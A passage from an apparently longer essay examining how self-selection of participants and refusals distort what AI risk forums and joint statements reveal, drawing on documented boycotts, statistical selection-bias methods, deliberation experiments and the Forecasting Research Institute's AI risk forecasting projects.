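Four well-documented cases show how people apply this reasoning. Two involve general AI summits, one a membership organisation concerned with how companies use AI, and one talks on facial recognition. None took place at a forum on catastrophic AI risk. They are evidence of how refusal and exit work, but they can't show how often people refuse invitations to AI risk forums.

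Yeshimabeit Milner, who heads Data for Black Lives, agreed to speak on a panel about equality at the 2022 Saudi Global AI Summit in Riyadh. She expected an audience of more than 3,000 researchers, officials and world leaders, and wanted to learn more about what American technology companies were doing in the region. Months later, a Saudi court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at Leeds University, to 34 years in prison for Twitter posts about the treatment of women. A coalition of activists called for a boycott, and Milner withdrew. In *No Humans Involved*, Milner (2022) writes that she could best influence the conversation "with our absence, not our presence". She also says that her organisation was already becoming more independent of governments, companies and large foundations.

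Milner's estimate of her audience hadn't changed, but speaking about equality in Riyadh that week would have done much more than before to help the hosts look tolerant. The boycott also meant she could do something useful by staying away. Her open letter appeared on the morning she was due to speak.

Birhane told Goudarzi (2025), in *AI for Good, with caveats*, that the organisers of the AI for Good Global Summit invite her every year to an informal panel conversation, and that she always declines because it isn't worth her time. She accepted in 2025 because they offered her a keynote speech, which gave her a better chance of getting her message across.

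Two hours before the speech, the organisers told her to change her slides or turn the talk into a conversation without visuals. By her account, she agreed to remove references to Gaza, Palestine and Israel and to replace the word "genocide" with "war crimes". She refused to remove a slide headed "No AI for War Crimes", with the logos of Microsoft, Amazon and other companies. The organisers told her to withdraw, but changed their minds about ten minutes later and let her speak. Coda Story reports that the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that runs the summit, said all speakers were welcome to share personal views but didn't deny demanding the cuts.

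Birhane therefore attended and dissented, though less than she had planned to. According to the podcast Computer Says Maybe, she later gave the full talk at MozFest, a festival on technology and society. She told Goudarzi that she was very unlikely to be invited to the summit again. If she is right, critics who dissent at one meeting may not be invited to the next, and someone who looks only at the later guest lists might conclude that they had lost interest.

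Birhane is also willing to meet people who fear catastrophe. In September 2025 she joined Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark at a small gathering at the Vatican (Trinity College Dublin, *Dr Abeba Birhane joins world leaders at AI summit at the Vatican*, 2025). The group issued a declaration about red lines for AI, and the gathering was much closer to an AI risk forum than the Geneva summit was. Her stated objections to the Geneva summit concern corporate influence and the format she was offered.

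The Partnership on AI brings AI companies together with universities and campaign groups. Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, announced on 13 October 2020 that it was resigning after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, Access Now said that civil society had an increasingly small role, and that it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. It also said that members' views differed so radically that the resulting papers were of little use to an organisation that wanted an outright ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance.

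Access Now had hoped to influence companies and gave up, so its estimate of p had fallen. It doesn't seem to have left because its own views had changed much. When it joined, it had already written in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles could only be a first step and that binding safeguards had to follow. It also wrote in the letter that it had learned from conversations with other members, which shows that people can learn from a forum and still decide it isn't worth their time.

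The Partnership's executive director, Terah Lyons, replied that it was working closely with technology companies to change their behavior. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* reports her reply and adds that the Partnership published its list of members but rarely said which of them had contributed to its policy papers. This makes L larger for a dissenting member, since outsiders may assume that the member supports papers it did not contribute to.

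In February 2014 the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration began bringing companies and privacy advocates together to write a voluntary code of conduct for facial recognition. In June 2015 all nine privacy advocates who had taken part throughout left on the same day. In a joint statement published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015), they said that the industry participants couldn't agree on any concrete situation in which a company should need people's permission to use facial recognition on them. This included a case the advocates considered extreme, in which a company that people had never heard of tracked them by name as they walked down a public street.

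They had followed something close to Fung's advice, and their reasons for leaving match several terms in the inequality. The term C partly captures EFF's complaint that the talks were no longer an effective use of its resources. Susan Grant of the Consumer Federation of America, another of the nine, thought that p had been low from the start. In *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw* (2015), she argues that companies had no incentive to agree to anything that might restrict their business. Sabatier warned against this kind of negotiation, with people who are content with things as they are.

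Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown University said that if all the active consumer groups left, nobody could call the talks "multistakeholder" any more, according to CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards*. He also complained that the trade associations had taken a harder line than the companies they represented, most of which already left facial recognition off unless customers turned it on. The talks might have gone differently if those companies had spoken for themselves.

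The talks continued after the advocates left. One industry participant said straight away that the companies could reach consensus on transparency, data security and other points without the advocates, and in June 2016 the talks produced a set of recommended practices. Eight critics, including several who had left, responded in U.S. PIRG's *So-called Multi-Stakeholder Process Was Skewed To Business* (2016) that the document merely "encouraged" companies to consider the most important issues. U.S. PIRG, a consumer organisation, also objected that the document still claimed to come from a multi-stakeholder process, so the walkout reduced its legitimacy only for readers who knew about it.

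There is little reason to think that the advocates could have strengthened the weak recommendations by staying for another year of meetings, since the companies had refused to give way even on the advocates' most extreme example. The advocates could also turn to state legislatures. Illinois and Texas already required companies to get permission, and the advocates hoped that other legislatures would do the same.

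### Refusals that leave no record

There seems to be no well-known case of an accelerationist or industry sceptic turning down an AI risk forum and publishing their reasons. Several have instead voiced their doubts at such forums or in public. *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Chuck Schumer's office, lists Andreessen. Swoboda and colleagues report that Aidan Gomez of Cohere criticised the focus on existential risk at the Bletchley summit.

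Groups with no published refusals may still decline invitations. A campaigner has a reason to refuse publicly, because her letter may reach more people than her panel would have. An investor who thinks a safety workshop would waste his time gains nothing by announcing this, so he says he's busy. The documented cases therefore overrepresent people whose work involves public protest. Ethics scholars may seem more inclined to refuse than accelerationists only because they are more inclined to explain their refusals.

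An accelerationist's absence from a forum doesn't show that he refused to come. He may never have received an invitation, or he may have preferred the movement's own events. The Independent describes a gathering of about 65 supporters of "e/acc" (effective accelerationism) and a club night that attracted hundreds. Some hosts may also keep accelerationists out. The post *Do I count as e/acc for exclusion purposes*, on the discussion site LessWrong, seems from its title to be about such a rule. Its writer doesn't quite share the accelerationists' views, but he doesn't want to stop them because he sees no risk of extinction from AI in the foreseeable future. A rule against e/acc supporters could easily deter him too.

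### Waiting for others to accept

So far each invitee has been treated as deciding alone, but most people ask who else is coming. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) studied decisions of this kind, using riots as an example. He defined a person's threshold as the share of a group that must join before she does. According to the summary of his paper, *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, this is the point at which her net benefits begin to exceed her net costs. In the inequality, company can raise p, because two dissenters are harder to ignore than one, and lower C, because being seen at a rival camp's meeting is less embarrassing if a friend is there too.

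Suppose an organiser invites ten sceptics to a forum on catastrophic risk. The first will come even if no other sceptic does. The second needs at least one other to come, the third needs at least two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs all nine others. The first accepts, so the second does too. With two coming, the third accepts, and so on until all ten are coming.

Suppose the first sceptic wants one other to accept before she does, so her threshold rises from 0 to 1 while everyone else's stays the same. Two people are now waiting for one acceptance, the other eight are waiting for more, and nobody comes. The average threshold has risen from 4.5 to 4.6. If instead the first sceptic keeps her threshold of 0 and the second raises his from 1 to 2, the average is again 4.6, but the first sceptic comes alone.

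Nine of the ten sceptics in each group had exactly the same attitude, but an organiser who saw only who came might think that the first group was open-minded and the second hostile. Attendance is therefore weak evidence of what a camp thinks about a forum, whether nobody comes or everybody does. In the first group, the tenth sceptic was extremely reluctant and came only because everyone else did.

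The example assumes that invitees can see who has accepted. If the organiser keeps the list private, they have to guess, and they will decline if they guess that too few others are going. The example also assumes that each additional acceptance makes attending more attractive. This may be wrong for someone worried about giving the forum legitimacy, because ten critics make a forum look balanced in a way that one token critic does not. An ethics scholar who expects a bad result whoever attends might become less willing to go as more of her colleagues accept.

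People can influence one another's decisions to leave in the same way. The nine privacy advocates left the facial recognition talks together, and Milner withdrew after other activists had called for a boycott. Any of them might have left alone, but leaving is easier with others, and a group that stays after its allies leave gives the process more legitimacy than it did before.

### Declining to sign

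People who stay to the end of a forum still have to decide whether to sign. By then they have already spent the time, and they can't improve the final text. What remains of the inequality is mostly R and L, along with what their own side will think when it sees their names.

Until the text is final, guests can bargain with their signatures if the others want them. A guest who refuses to sign without a paragraph on discrimination may get it if the organisers think the statement would look worse without her. The privacy advocates had little bargaining power because the companies were willing to go on without them, though Sabatier's consensus rule would have given the advocates more.

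The best-known AI statement that people publicly declined to support is the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause. It didn't come out of a forum, and people could sign it without attending anything, so it shows why people decline to sign separately from why they refuse invitations or leave. Bristow and colleagues report that one reason researchers gave for attacking the letter instead of signing it was that it disregarded harms the industry was already causing.

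These critics objected to the letter's reasons at least as much as to its request. A scholar who thinks AI companies are reckless might welcome a six-month pause. But if she signs, she also appears to endorse the argument that they should pause because of a danger she considers far-fetched, and she lends her reputation to a movement she thinks is drawing attention away from her own work. With L that large, she may refuse to sign even if she supports the policy.

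The list of signatories doesn't show why a name is missing. An accelerationist would have refused to sign because he objected to the pause itself, while another person who refused might have welcomed the pause. The list also leaves out the many people who agreed with the letter but never got round to signing it, or never heard of it.

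## How selection distorts conclusions about learning

Organisers who publish a joint statement usually hope readers will infer more than that some people signed it. They may say that the participants agree, that the discussion changed minds, or that opposing coalitions have moved closer together. Each of these claims needs different evidence, although the same list of names can seem to support all three.

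| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The participants agree | Lists of everyone who attended and everyone who signed, and a text specific enough that someone could have refused it |
| The participants moved | Each person's answers to the same questions before and after the forum, and answers from similar people who did not attend |
| The coalitions moved | Lasting changes in what members who stayed away believe, or in what their organisations lobby for |

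A signature shows only that someone agrees. Yoshua Bengio's signature on the Oxford statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, for example, is no evidence that the meeting changed his mind, because he had already signed the statement on extinction. Even someone whose mind a meeting did change might have no effect on her coalition. An ethics scholar who comes home from a forum newly worried about losing control of AI may persuade her colleagues, or they may decide that she has joined the other side, in which case her coalition would lose a member without changing its position.

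### Agreement in a room where nobody moved

Suppose the invented forum's 40 participants came from a field of 1,000, and each camp supports a draft statement at the same rate inside the forum as outside it.

| | People in the field | Share who back the statement | Backers in the field | Seats in the room | Expected backers in the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 400 | 90% | 360 | 34 | 30.6 |
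| AI ethics scholars | 300 | 30% | 90 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Accelerationists or industry sceptics | 300 | 10% | 30 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 48% | 480 | 40 | 32 |

Support is 48% in the field and 80% among the forum's 40 participants, even though nobody has changed their mind. If the eight participants who don't support the statement don't sign it, the published version lists 32 names and shows no dissent.

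Comparing one year's forum with the next doesn't solve the problem. Suppose last year's forum had 20 concerned participants, ten ethics scholars, and ten accelerationists or industry sceptics. Support would have been 55%, so the organisers could report a rise of 25 percentage points even though no one's opinion had changed. Persuasion would have a much smaller effect. If this year's discussion persuaded all six participants from outside the concerned camp, support would rise only from 80% to about 92%.

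An organiser can correct for the mix of camps by calculating support in each camp separately and then weighting the camps by their size in the field. That gives exactly 48% here, but only because the example assumes that the ethics scholars who came think like those who didn't. A scholar who believes that all talk of extinction does harm is among the least likely to come. The two accelerationists or industry sceptics in the room would each stand in for 150 others. If one of them backed the statement, along with three of the four ethics scholars, the weighted estimate would be 73.5%.

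### Movement among the people who came

Organisers who ask people the same questions before and after a forum can find out whether those people moved. They still can't tell how far the forum would have moved everyone else. The average change among people who attend has three parts:

E[change | attend] = E[effect] + (E[effect | attend] − E[effect]) + E[change anyway | attend]

E stands for an average, and "| attend" restricts it to people who attended. The forum's effect on a person is how much she would change if she attended minus how much she would change if she didn't. The right-hand side is the sum of the average effect the forum would have on the whole coalition, the extra effect on the kind of people who attend, and the change those people would have made without the forum.

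Suppose 100 people oppose a statement and 20 of them are open to persuasion. Attending a forum would move each of those 20 by 10 points on a 100-point scale and would not move the other 80, so the average effect across all 100 is 2 points. If everyone is invited, and half of the open people and a tenth of the others accept, then 10 open people and 8 others attend. Their average change is 100 ÷ 18, or 5.6 points. Even with perfect measurement, the organisers would find a change nearly three times the average effect for all 100.

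The participants did move by 5.6 points on average. If all 100 opponents had attended, the coalition would have moved by an average of 2 points. The actual forum moved it by only 1 point, because ten people moved by 10 points each and the other 90 did not move. The coalition would move further only if the participants persuaded their allies afterward.

There is some evidence that openness to opposing views affects how people respond to deliberation. *Deliberation within and across Enclaves* (Grönlund, Herne and Setälä 2013) reports a 2012 experiment in which 207 people from the Turku region of Finland, some for and some against immigration, discussed the subject for a day. Participants who agreed that people on the other side might have good grounds for their opinions became more favourable to immigration than those who disagreed. People with this attitude are probably also more willing to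 accept an invitation from an opponent.

When a subject is in the news, participants' views can change a lot even without the discussion. If an alarming accident between the two surveys raised everyone's concern by 3 points, the organisers in the example would record an 8.6-point change, and a careless reader might attribute all of it to the discussion. Organisers can remove the effect of the news by comparing participants with people who didn't attend, if both groups would have reacted to the news in the same way.

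*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment inside a Deliberative Poll, an event at which a random sample of the public discusses an issue with the help of briefings and experts. The experiment measured how discussion affected attitudes to airport expansion and revenue-sharing around New Haven, Connecticut. An AI forum could split its participants at random, give the two halves different topics in the morning, and survey everyone about both topics at lunch. Each half would serve as the control group for the topic it hadn't discussed. This would isolate the effect of discussion on the people who came, but it wouldn't show how those who refused would have reacted.

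### Errors in the other direction

Selection can also make a forum look less useful than it was. Some organisers might measure success by how much participants' opinions converge. Participants in a within-coalition forum already largely agree at the start, so their opinions can't converge much, even if they learn a great deal about how one country could check that another is respecting a red line. The board of pins at The Curve had a related problem, since anyone who started at 10 couldn't go higher.

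Organisers may also pick people who are unlikely to change their minds. A public debate needs well-known speakers, and the reputation of someone known for a position, and sometimes their salary, depends on keeping it. Suppose a preference for famous opponents swaps the two attendance rates in the earlier example, so that a tenth of the open people attend and half of the rest do. Two open people and 40 others come, and their average change is 20 ÷ 42, or about 0.5 points. The same 100 opponents, whose average change would be 2 points if all of them attended, can therefore produce a result of 5.6 or 0.5 points depending on who comes. This kind of selection could have contributed to the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that worried and sceptical forecasters barely converged.

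The direction of the error isn't always obvious. In the Finnish experiment, the opponents of immigration who attended were more moderate than those who stayed away, but among those who attended, the strongest opponents changed their views more than the moderate ones. If the strong opponents who stayed away would have changed their views as much, the experiment underestimated the effect of discussion, even though moderates might seem easier to persuade.

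### Movement without persuasion

The strong opponents may have moved further partly because of regression to the mean. A survey answer reflects a person's usual opinion, but it can also reflect her mood, a misread question or something she saw on the news. When organisers choose people because their answers are extreme, some of those answers are extreme partly by chance. Those people's next answers will, on average, be closer to the middle.

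The size of this effect depends on how consistent people's answers are. Let m be the average score in the field and x the average first score of the people chosen. Let r be the correlation between two sets of answers when nobody's real opinion has changed. If the spread of answers is the same both times, the chosen group's expected second score is m + r(x − m). Suppose the field averages 50 on a 100-point scale of concern about AI, the chosen opponents average 10, and r is 0.8. Their expected second score is 50 − 0.8 × 40 = 18. They would appear to have become 8 points more concerned even if they had not attended the forum.

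Something similar may have happened in Finland. Grönlund and colleagues left out people with moderate opinions and had a control group that filled in the surveys without joining the discussion. On their scale from 0 (against immigration) to 14 (in favour), the 194 opponents in the control group rose from 4.21 to 4.70, while the 175 supporters fell from 10.06 to 9.55. Grönlund and colleagues suggest that taking the surveys made people think more about immigration, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern.

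People who leave early can also make opinion appear to shift. Suppose ten opponents answer a survey at the start of a forum. Four score 5 and six score 30, so the average is 20. If the four low scorers leave before a second survey and the other six repeat their answers, the average rises to 30. Organisers can avoid this mistake by comparing each person's second answer with their first, but they will still miss any change in the people who left, who may have become more hostile.

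More than half of the opponents of immigration invited by the Finnish researchers did not come, although everyone invited had already volunteered and the researchers offered participants a gift certificate worth 90 euros. Only 86 of the 183 invited opponents came, compared with 121 of the 183 invited supporters. The invited opponents had an average tolerance score of 4.33 and those who came had an average of 4.68, which implies about 4.0 for the absentees. Anyone who compared the opponents who came with all those invited would have found them 0.35 points more tolerant before the discussion began.

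### What ten participants can reveal about fifty invitees

Organisers seldom know how the people who refused would have reacted, but they can work out the range of possibilities. Suppose they invite 50 opponents, ten attend, and the forum changes the minds of four. Let q be the unknown share of the 40 absentees whose minds it would also have changed. The share of all 50 invitees who would have changed is

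0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × q = 0.08 + 0.8q

Since q can't be below 0 or above 1, the answer lies between 8% and 88%.

The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind. His *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1989) considers cases in which researchers observe an outcome only for a selected part of a sample. It shows that if the outcome has known limits, those limits are enough to bound its average. *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019), a blog post on econometrics, applies the same reasoning to the effect of a treatment. The overall average splits into a part researchers can observe and a part they can't, and the worst-case bounds come from giving everyone in the unobserved part the lowest possible value and then the highest.

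The range in the example is 80 percentage points wide because 80% of the invitees stayed away. Asking the ten participants better questions won't narrow it. If 40 people had attended and 16 had changed their minds, the rate among participants would still have been 40%, but the range for all the invitees would have been 32% to 52%. In history A, where six of the 50 opponents came, the range would be 88 points wide however many of those six changed their minds.

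An extra assumption can narrow the range without more participants. If absentees are no easier to persuade than the people who attended, q is at most 0.4, and the upper limit falls from 88% to 40%. The organisers' own result of four out of ten is then the upper limit, although they might naturally report it as the estimate. The assumption is reasonable if people stayed away because their minds were made up, but doubtful if they were busy or if the organisers had filled the seats with professional advocates. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, writes that inference always requires assumptions as well as data, so organisers should at least say which assumption they are making.

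Even the wide range holds only if all four changes were lasting effects of the forum. If two of those four people would have changed their minds anyway, for example, the lower limit drops from 8% to 4%. The calculation also covers only the 50 people invited, who may not be typical of their coalition.

### What a statistical correction would require

Economists have a well-known method for producing a single estimate instead of a range when a sample is self-selected. Heckman (1979), in *Sample selection bias as a specification error*, treated selection bias as the result of leaving out a variable. People who attend a forum may differ from other invitees in unmeasured ways, such as being more curious about the other side. If curious people also change their minds more, an analysis that ignores curiosity will overestimate how much the other invitees would have changed theirs.

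Heckman's correction has two stages. In the first, the analyst uses records on everyone invited, including those who refused, to estimate each person's chance of attending. From this she calculates how keen, on average, attendees with that chance must have been. In the second stage, she includes this estimated keenness when analysing how much the participants changed.

Suppose the organisers invite 20 opponents and offer free travel to ten of them, chosen at random. Eight of the ten with free travel attend, and so do two of the ten without it. If keenness follows a bell curve, as the method usually assumes, the eight are on average only 0.35 standard deviations keener than a typical invitee, because most of those offered free travel came. The two who paid their own way are on average 1.40 standard deviations keener.

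Now suppose that the eight moved by 3 points on average and the two by 6. The two were 1.05 standard deviations keener than the eight and moved 3 points more, so each standard deviation of keenness adds about 2.9 points. The eight were 0.35 standard deviations keener than the typical invitee, which accounts for about 1 of their 3 points (0.35 × 2.9). Subtracting that leaves an estimated effect of 2 points on a typical invitee.

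Free travel makes this possible because it affects who attends but presumably not how anyone responds to an argument. *Is the Magic Still There*, a paper about criminologists' use of the method, stresses the fundamental importance of variables that influence selection but not the outcome. Most forums have no such variable. An invitee's camp, job and seniority affect whether she comes, but they probably also affect how she reacts once she is there.

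Without such a variable, the estimated keenness may largely duplicate the characteristics already in the analysis, which makes their effects very hard to separate. Statisticians call this collinearity. Puhani's *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique* (2000) reviews simulation studies of the method and strongly recommends checking for collinearity before choosing how to estimate the model. *Is the Magic Still There* also lists using the method on yes-or-no outcomes among its common misapplications. Whether someone changed her mind is a yes-or-no outcome, so organisers would do better to measure how far her view moved.

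A more basic problem is that small forums have too few people to estimate this correction precisely. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between the average of eight people and the average of two has a standard error of about 4 points, which is larger than the 3-point difference the correction in the example depends on. Outsiders usually can't attempt the calculation at all, because organisers seldom publish the names of the people who refused.

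Collecting more background information about participants may not do much to correct for selection. *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?* (Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2017) compared participants in a Finnish deliberation experiment on immigration whose opinions became more extreme with those whose opinions became more moderate. It found no differences in their socioeconomic, cognitive or affective profiles. If such traits don't distinguish the two groups, weighting participants by them is unlikely to show how the opinions of people who didn't take part would have changed.

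### When like-minded people talk to one another

A forum that gathers only one camp can still change its participants' opinions. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports on discussions among 63 citizens of Colorado. Some groups came from Boulder, where most people are liberal, and others from Colorado Springs, where most are conservative. All the groups discussed same-sex civil unions, affirmative action and global warming, without moderators, briefing material or rules. By the end, the liberals had become more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative.

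*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that even participants' anonymous opinions became more extreme and more alike, so they weren't only conforming in public. An organiser in Boulder could therefore have published a joint statement on global warming, with before-and-after surveys accurately showing that participants had changed their views and agreed more than they had that morning. The views of the two cities would still have moved further apart.

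Grönlund and colleagues give several reasons why this happens. People in a like-minded group draw on a limited stock of arguments, nearly all for the same side. They may want to fit in, and those who think their opinion is unpopular may keep quiet. At a meeting of scientists who all fear an AI catastrophe, each could learn the others' reasons for worrying in addition to their own. Those reasons may be good, but the scientists would have had little chance to hear a well-informed sceptic's response to them.

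The Colorado experiment had no mixed groups, so it can't show what the same people would have done in groups with opponents. Grönlund and colleagues tested this in Finland. They randomly assigned participants to 15 like-minded groups or 11 mixed groups. Each mixed group had four opponents and four supporters of immigration. Everyone heard the same briefing on basic facts. In each group, a trained moderator read out rules about justifying one's opinions and respecting those of others, and the group then talked for about four hours, including lunch. The last column of the table gives each change minus the control group's change, which was +0.49 for opponents and −0.51 for supporters.

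| | Before | After | Change | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents in like-minded groups (42) | 5.05 | 5.73 | +0.67 | +0.18 |
| Opponents in mixed groups (44) | 4.33 | 6.12 | +1.80 | +1.31 |
| Supporters in like-minded groups (77) | 10.44 | 10.73 | +0.29 | +0.80 |
| Supporters in mixed groups (44) | 9.95 | 9.90 | −0.06 | +0.45 |

Opponents of immigration who talked only to each other became slightly more tolerant, rather than more hostile as the Colorado pattern would suggest. Grönlund and colleagues conclude that the norms of deliberation curb polarisation. But opponents in the control group, who never joined a discussion, became more tolerant by nearly as much, which makes this conclusion less secure. Supporters in the control group drifted towards the middle, while those in like-minded groups moved away from it, which looks like modest polarisation.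 The comparison is rough because the groups started from different levels, but it suggests that a good format reduced polarisation without eliminating it.

Opponents who met the other side in mixed groups moved almost three times as far as those in like-minded groups. Three weeks later the difference was smaller, with a total change of 1.99 points for the mixed groups and 1.10 for the like-minded. Supporters in mixed groups hardly moved. The two camps came closer because the opponents moved, and an organiser who reported only that the gap had narrowed would have hidden this.

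Participants also answered more factual questions about immigration correctly, rising from 43% to 63%, with similar gains in like-minded and mixed groups. But these gains did not explain who changed their attitude. So even if a forum taught its participants a lot about how AI models work, that alone would be no reason to expect them to agree about the danger.

In an experiment in *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019), people discussed a linguistic minority with others who shared their attitude to it. The researchers randomly assigned some groups to follow deliberative norms and let the rest talk freely. Opinions became more extreme in the free discussions but not in the groups with norms. The long dinner conversations that many guests at AI forums enjoy most are closer to the free discussions. Organisers of a within-coalition forum can therefore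 use deliberative norms to limit polarisation, even if no opponent accepts their invitation.

When groups are mixed and also have briefings and moderators, polarisation seems no more common than chance would produce. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) studied 372 small groups at 21 Deliberative Polls, treating each group's opinions on each issue it discussed as one case, for a total of 2,601. The group's average moved towards the nearer extreme in 45.4% of cases. Opinions within the group became more alike in 59.5%, though usually by very little. James Fishkin, one of the four researchers, invented the Deliberative Poll and has an interest in its reputation, but the number of cases makes the result hard to dismiss. Because individual groups moved in both directions, a single forum is poor evidence about discussion in general.

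These findings may not apply to a forum that has to produce a joint text. Participants in a Deliberative Poll answer an anonymous questionnaire at the end and don't have to agree on anything. Agreeing on a joint text is a collective decision, and Luskin and colleagues accept that asking a group to make one may alter the effects of its discussion.

*Deliberation in group decisions* reports a laboratory experiment in which like-minded and mixed groups had to decide together how to divide money. Some groups had to reach a unanimous decision, and others used the median of their votes. *Deliberation and Polarization*, a preprint that seems to describe the same experiment, explains that the 216 participants were dividing real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. Discussion made their preferences more moderate under both voting rules, even in groups where everyone had started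 out selfish. Requiring unanimity therefore does not seem to push groups to extremes by itself. But the participants were dividing only a little money, and nobody was going to publish their names with the result.

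## What happened when organisers recruited opponents

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice recruited people who disagreed about AI risk, given them weeks or months to argue, and tracked their forecasts. Both times, the two sides ended almost as far apart as they had started. This could mean that debate rarely changes minds about AI risk, even when opponents attend. But the result also depends on which opponents the Institute chose, how it found them and what it asked them.

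### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The first project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. They estimated the chances of several kinds of disaster, including those caused by AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. They worked on the questions together, and the organisers gave them incentives to share persuasive arguments.

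These incentives made little difference to the gap between the groups. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For AI-caused catastrophe, a broader category, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for every cause of extinction, but the difference was largest for AI.

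Readers of the results had several explanations for this. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never met the arguments for AI risk before, and thought a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Damien Laird, who wrote a post-mortem of the tournament, thought that teams engaged less as it went on, posting fewer comments and messages. If so, the final medians are hard to interpret, because an estimate left unchanged by a superforecaster who stopped reading her team's messages partway through would look the same as one she had reconsidered and kept.

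Peter McCluskey, who took part, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. The Institute says its experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, but also graduate students with backgrounds in synthetic biology and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general. McCluskey also admitted that he wasn't ready to argue with people who thought recent AI progress was hype. He had spent so much time on LessWrong, where many people worry about AI, that he had mostly forgotten some intelligent people held that view. Someone who has discussed AI risk only with people who agree with him may know the subject well and still argue poorly with opponents.

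AI has since advanced faster than either group expected on at least one well-known test. In 2022, the superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts predicted 2030. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites papers from 2025 as evidence that AI systems can already do well enough to win one.

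This is a reason to trust the experts a little more about the speed of AI progress, but it is much weaker evidence about extinction. A superforecaster can accept that her forecast about mathematics was ten years out and still doubt that an AI that excels at mathematics would try to kill everyone, or be able to. The experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments anyway. In the Institute's second project, one question was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The participants' own forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, slightly widen the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents.

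### Two months of argument between 22 people

The second project, in April and May 2023, was meant to find out why the groups had not converged. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents show they can describe each other's views fairly and then agree on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and six colleagues published the full report in 2024, and a journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

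Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned people spent eight weeks on one main question, whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the human population below a million, or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. On the calls they had to summarise each other's views before looking for questions whose answers might change those views. Moderators joined most of the calls and stepped in when the forum became combative.

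The Institute paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31, partly because the sceptics did extra preparation. The organisers asked them to read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. They also held three question-and-answer sessions, attended mostly by sceptics, with AI risk experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no similar reading list for the concerned participants. If hearing the other side's case were enough to change people's minds, the sceptics should have changed theirs the most.

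| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they became more worried as a group. Five of them raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one raised theirs only to correct a typing error. Among the concerned, six lowered their forecasts and nobody raised theirs.

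Most of the six who became less worried did not credit the sceptics. Three cited policy responses to AI, as GPT-4 had just come out and regulators and the public were starting to react. One of them halved a forecast of 60%, partly because a slowdown of AI research now seemed more likely. This participant mentioned a public statement by most of the leading figures in the field, probably the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and one gave no reason. The project had no control group, so nobody knows how much forecasts fell that spring among similar people who didn't take part.

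Measuring the changes in percentage points makes the sceptics look more stubborn than they were. The two medians moved by similar proportions. The sceptical median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, which raises the odds of a catastrophe by a fifth, and the concerned median fell from 25% to 20%, which lowers them by a quarter. But the medians had started so far apart that a large gap remained. The concerned median was 250 times the sceptical one at the start and still about 167 times as high at the end.

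A sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently expect to move far. If she could predict that new evidence would make her more worried on average, she should be more worried already, so her forecast today has to equal the average of the forecasts she expects to hold later. The chance she gives to ever holding a forecast of x or more therefore can't exceed her present forecast divided by x. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that, at 0.1%, she can give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%. To meet the median concerned participant halfway, at about 12.5%, she would have to come across evidence she had given at most a 0.8% chance of seeing. She could still be persuaded, because unlikely things happen and people are not perfectly consistent, but we should expect careful people with very low forecasts to move only a little in percentage points.

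### Looking for a question that would settle it

Much of the project went into finding "cruxes", questions whose answers would change what people believed. The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of these questions and spent about an hour each on four more detailed ones.

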